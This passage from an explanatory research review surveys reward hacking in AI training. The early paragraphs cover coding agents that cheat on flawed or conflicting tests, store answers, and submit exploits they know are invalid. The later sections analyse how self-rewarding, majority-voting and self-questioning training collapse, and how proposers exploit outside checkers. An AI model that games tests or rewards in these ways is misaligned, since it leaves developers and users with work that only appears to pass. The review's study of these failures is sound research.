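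These comparisons are suggestive but confounded. The DeepSeek models differ in all their later training, and some of the weaker models in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' pairs couldn't get far enough in a task to exploit it. The researchers say they can't tell whether training rewarded particular exploits or taught a style of persistent problem-solving that finds them. Gui's view that the searches are a "learned shortcut" from leaky training environments is plausible, but his study didn't test it. Hu and colleagues come closer to testing it, because they trained the models themselves and saw hacking emerge in all four. Source models that had only the documents, or only the reinforcement learning, passed on almost no exploits.

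Unclear instructions matter most when the tests and the description disagree. In *EvilGenie*, agents stored answers far more often on the nine ambiguous problems, some of which were nearly impossible to pass otherwise. On the *ImpossibleBench* contest problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85 percent of the time when given looser prompts. A prompt that told them to stop when they found a flawed test reduced this to 1 percent for GPT-5 and 33 percent for o3. Gabor and colleagues add that correcting a wrong test is arguably what a user would want, even if the instructions forbid it.

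Clear instructions were much less effective on larger tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the strict prompt lowered GPT-5's cheating only from 66 to 54 percent. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that naming the specific exploit and forbidding it reduced gaming for nearly every model but didn't eliminate it, and developers can't name exploits they haven't thought of. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges found reward hacking in 57.1 percent of runs by seven agents. Prompting the agents to consider whether their results were valid lowered the rate by only 6.2 points. Unclear instructions can't explain why the agents often submitted an exploit after recognising that it was invalid.

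## Models that set their own tasks and grade their own answers

A coding agent that stores answers exploits tests that people wrote. But developers sometimes have the model itself write problems, grade answers, or do both, because correct answers are expensive to collect and get harder to find as models approach expert ability. How this goes wrong depends largely on which parts of the process the model does not control.

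### Marking its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a model writes several answers to an instruction and then scores them. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reprints the scoring prompt, which awards up to five points, including one for relevance and one for covering a substantial part of the question. The model then trains with DPO on pairs of higher-scoring and lower-scoring answers. The updated model writes and scores the answers in the next round.

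After three rounds of training on answers it graded itself, Llama 2 70B beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, and it also became a better judge. People wrote the grading rubric, but the model applies it, so if the model overrates some kinds of answers, training can make them more common. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that the method does poorly in mathematics, where an answer can be relevant and thorough but still wrong.

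*J-Zero* (2026) trains a challenger, a solver and a judge together. It labels some pairs of answers by their origin, ranking the solver's answer above the challenger's and an answer assembled from subtasks above its alternative. An independent evaluator preferred the solver's answer in more than 60 percent of comparisons in every round. In the first round, it preferred the assembled answer in only 21.1 percent of comparisons, so most of those labels were wrong.

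### Voting on the right answer

Majority voting replaces the judge with agreement. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used it to train a model on mathematics problems without showing it any answers:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems.
2. A program finds the most common final answer to each problem.
3. Every solution with that answer earns 1, and every other solution earns 0.
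4. The model trains on these rewards, and the loop starts again with new problems.

People choose the problems and set the counting rule, but the model's own samples determine which answer counts as correct, so the learning process is riggable.

Suppose the model writes ten solutions to a problem, and all its wrong solutions give the same wrong answer:

| Final answers | Reward for a right answer | Reward for a wrong answer | Average reward |
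|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 4 right | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 4 wrong, 6 right | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 10 wrong | – | 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 right | 1 | – | 1.0 |

The average reward depends only on how many solutions agree. In the first row, training makes the wrong answer more likely.

Taking more samples doesn't fix this. If each solution has a 40 percent chance of being right, a vote among ten picks the right answer 27 percent of the time, with ties broken at random, and a vote among 32 picks it about 12 percent of the time. A larger vote helps if each solution has a 60 percent chance of being right. Ten samples then pick the right answer 73 percent of the time, and 32 pick it about 88 percent of the time.

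He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where repeated voting leads. Let *p* be the probability of the majority answer and λ the weight on a KL penalty for moving away from the current model. If each round reached the best policy for its reward, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\lambda}}{p\,e^{1/\lambda} + 1 - p}$$

With λ = 1, a majority of 0.6 grows to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97 over three rounds. In real training, each update produces only part of that increase. He et al. prove that training still converges on the first majority answer, right or wrong, provided the majority never changes.

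### One answer to every problem

The early gains are large. Shafayat and colleagues used voting to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each of three problem sets, then tested it on contests it hadn't trained on. Peak accuracy was roughly double the base model's with each set, and with two of them it matched the accuracy from training with the correct answers.

The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. On this set, voting reached 75 percent of the final performance of training with correct answers. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the model's self-assigned reward rose sharply. The collapsed model wrote essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem, so its answers agreed with each other and won the vote.

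*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller Qwen model. Asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. The model could evidently still solve the problems, but both solutions earned the full reward, which depended only on the final answer.

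He et al. repeated the experiment with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and five kinds of self-generated reward, including voting and several measures of the model's confidence. They tuned each method separately, but performance eventually declined in nearly every setting, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The reward formula determined how the model collapsed. When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, the model wrote very short answers, because each extra word multiplies that probability by another number below 1. When the reward was average certainty per word, the model repeated itself.

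Other replications found similar results. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that voting accuracy fell sharply on three Qwen models, and *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that confidence rewards help early in programming but later risk reinforcing wrong solutions. The starting model strongly affects when training fails. In He and colleagues' tests, a base Llama model failed by step 40, while a small Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept more than 80 percent of its rewards accurate throughout.

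### Why wrong votes do little harm at first

Voting raises accuracy on new problems, which is surprising if it only strengthens answers the model already prefers. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems for which almost every vote was wrong, and it still improved on two contests.

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation for how a model can still learn when some labels are wrong. Each update to the model's weights combines the signals from a batch of problems. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own signal accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem. Signals from wrong labels mostly cancel when they push the weights in unrelated directions, while signals from correct labels share a direction and add up.

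One experiment tested how reward errors affect training by deliberately corrupting correct rewards. Flipping about 20 percent of them at random left the expected update pointing in the right direction, with a cosine of about 1 to the uncorrupted update. Flipping the same share by a rule that marked long correct answers wrong and short incorrect ones right reduced the cosine to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31 percent, the cosine was −0.13, so training pushed slightly the wrong way. The errors from voting behaved like the random flips.

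Training on correct answers still worked better than training on majority votes. After 20 steps on Qwen3-4B-Base, the accuracy of the model's majority answer on 500 test problems had risen from 74.7 percent to 77.2 percent with voting and to 84.5 percent with correct answers. These runs also ended long before the point where other researchers saw a collapse. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues tracked, voting errors already accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

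### Why more problems can make it worse

He and colleagues varied the number of training problems while keeping the number of updates at 600. Models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, but those trained on 512 or more hacked the reward. This is odd, since more data usually protects against overfitting.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains the effect of problem-set size through two competing processes. The model gradually settles on an answer to each problem, while a shared bias, such as a preference for a particular number, moves all its answers the same way. With *N* problems, each gets only 1/*N* of the training, so individual answers settle more slowly. The shared bias draws on every problem at once and grows at a rate that doesn't depend on *N*. A larger set therefore gives the bias longer to grow before the individual answers are firm enough to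 resist it.

In Ding's simplified model, each problem has two possible answers and three samples vote. The simulations put the critical number of problems at roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\kappa^2 \ln\!\left[\dfrac{0.0962}{p(1-p)(2p-1)}\right]}$$

where *p* is the starting probability of the preferred answer and κ measures how strongly the shared bias affects each problem. Take κ = 0.1 as an illustration. If *p* is 0.6, collapse begins at about 370 problems, and if *p* is 0.7, at about 1,900. Above 0.79, small shared biases die out however many problems there are.

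Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. But predictions based on the network's initial state underestimated how often it would collapse, so the formula explains why size matters better than it predicts how many problems are safe.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest three remedies. Developers can stop training early, using a few problems with known answers to detect when performance peaks; 1 percent of the DAPO problems was enough for this. They can train on only the easiest third of the problems, which significantly delayed the hacking. Or they can take the votes from a fixed copy of the starting model, so that the model being trained can't change its labels by agreeing with itself. This was more stable than using current votes and worked about as well. In tests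 by Wilson and colleagues, however, fixed votes delivered far less of the useful update than current ones, despite being nearly as accurate.

*Co-rewarding* also uses votes on a rephrased version of each problem, and its voting accuracy stayed stable. But a model that answers 0 to everything would still match those votes and be rewarded. The method seems to make this collapse harder to reach while leaving its reward unchanged.

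### Writing problems for itself

A fixed set of problems eventually becomes too easy or runs out. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies R-Zero, a system that writes its own problems. It alternates between training two copies of a model, a questioner that writes problems and a solver that answers each one several times. The questioner earns the most reward when half the solver's answers match the most common one, and it loses reward for writing repetitive problems. The solver then trains on the problems of medium difficulty, with its most common answer to each treated as correct.

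*Explorer-Zero* (2026) uses a typical difficulty reward,

$$R = 1 - |2s - 1|$$

where *s* is the share of attempts that succeed. R-Zero has no correct answers, so it uses the share that agree. On this formula, a problem that splits ten answers five to five earns 1, a six-to-four split earns 0.8, and a unanimous answer earns 0. The six-to-four problem earns 0.8 even if the six are wrong. So does a question with a missing condition, if the solver fills the gap in different ways. People fix the formulas, but no person or program checks whether a problem makes sense.

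Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol check samples of the problems. The share of valid ones fell from 76.5 percent in the first round to 39.5 percent in the fifth. Selecting for middling agreement lowered the share further, to 27.6 percent of the problems that passed the filter. The penalty for repetition also did not detect similar problems when they were worded differently. Three types of problem made up 59.5 percent of a sample from the fifth round, and the penalty treated the most common type as 22 different groups.

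The solver's average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.17 to 49.10 in three rounds, but by the tenth round it had fallen to 11.57 points below its starting value. To test whether invalid problems contributed to the decline, Li and colleagues repaired the 507 invalid problems in a set of 1,273. Training on the repaired set gave a final score of 49.91, compared with 46.54 for the original set.

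Their remedy, R-Quest, first trains the solver to recognise invalid problems. The questioner loses reward if more than half of nine responses reject its problem. It also earns no reward if a frozen copy of the base model judges the problem to be of the same type as any of eight others from the batch. A problem passes this check about 43 percent of the time if its type makes up 10 percent of the batch, and 6 percent of the time if its type makes up 30 percent. After ten rounds, the solver scored 5.75 points higher than the base model. The system wasn't fully self-taught, because GPT-5.6-Sol labelled the data used to teach the solver about invalid problems, and the solver kept training on that data in every round.

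Other systems restrict the question writer in different ways. *G-Zero* (2026) penalises long text, since its question writer could otherwise earn reward by being verbose. *D²Evo* (2026) has the question writer work from real problems of medium difficulty, so that it doesn't drift towards trivial or unsolvable ones.

### What an outside checker prevents

A program can grade the answers instead. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model proposes tasks and solves them, while an environment checks that each task is valid and supplies the correct answer. If the task is to predict what a piece of code prints, for example, the environment runs the code. The solver no longer gets reward for agreeing on a wrong answer, but the model still chooses which code the environment runs.

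Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separated the two jobs of checking tasks and checking answers. Their filter admitted a Python program only if it ran and printed the same output twice. The proposer earned 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the real output or the output that the proposer itself had claimed. The solver earned reward for matching the real output or for agreeing with its other attempts. The researchers repeated the tests in a tiny programming language whose programs always have one definite result. Accuracy before training was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the tiny language:

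| Filter | Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own claim | Real output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

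The fourth row is the important one because it shows that checking only the answers moved the exploit to the choice of tasks. The executor determined both rewards, but the Python solver still collapsed because the proposer had moved towards programs whose output depends on random ordering, the display of decimals or side effects. Nobody can predict such output, so the solver fails and the proposer earns close to the maximum reward. In the tiny language, where such programs can't exist, solvers graded on the real output stayed near their starting accuracy.

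Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough to keep training stable under every reward they tested. A strict filter can't be enough in general, because training with majority voting collapsed even on DAPO's problems, which came from people and have known answers. Pu and colleagues' filtered runs may have been too short to collapse, or the majority answer may usually be right when the task is to predict the output of short programs.

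A filter also has to let very few failing programs through. When the solver trained on agreement and the filter let through 5 percent of the failing programs, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on new problems of the same kind held up until the filter let through 40 percent, and average accuracy over several kinds of problem held up even longer, so developers who watched only test scores would have noticed the problem late.

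Tests are a weaker check when the model writes them. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), the proposer writes the tests for its coding problems and gets a reward of 1 if the solver passes some but not all of them. If one of ten tests is wrong, a correct program passes the other nine, and the proposer gets full reward because of its mistake. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) replaces tests with formal verification, which proves that a program meets its specification. The solver can't pass by luck or by storing answers, but the proposer still writes the specification, and a proof can't show that the specification describes a useful program.

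A model can sometimes check its own work if checking is much easier than solving. In a study by He and colleagues, models trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, verified their own solutions. Reward accuracy dipped around step 200, apparently because the model was exploiting its own checks, and then recovered to above 50 percent. Real performance kept rising. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while its instruction-tuned version succeeded with both, so the method seems to depend on how well the model follows instructions.

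A model that avoids collapse can still stop improving. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a model that writes and answers its own search questions made most of its progress early, and further rounds added little or nothing. Pu and colleagues also found a ceiling in their stable runs, which they attribute to the proposer's limited ability to come up with new problems.
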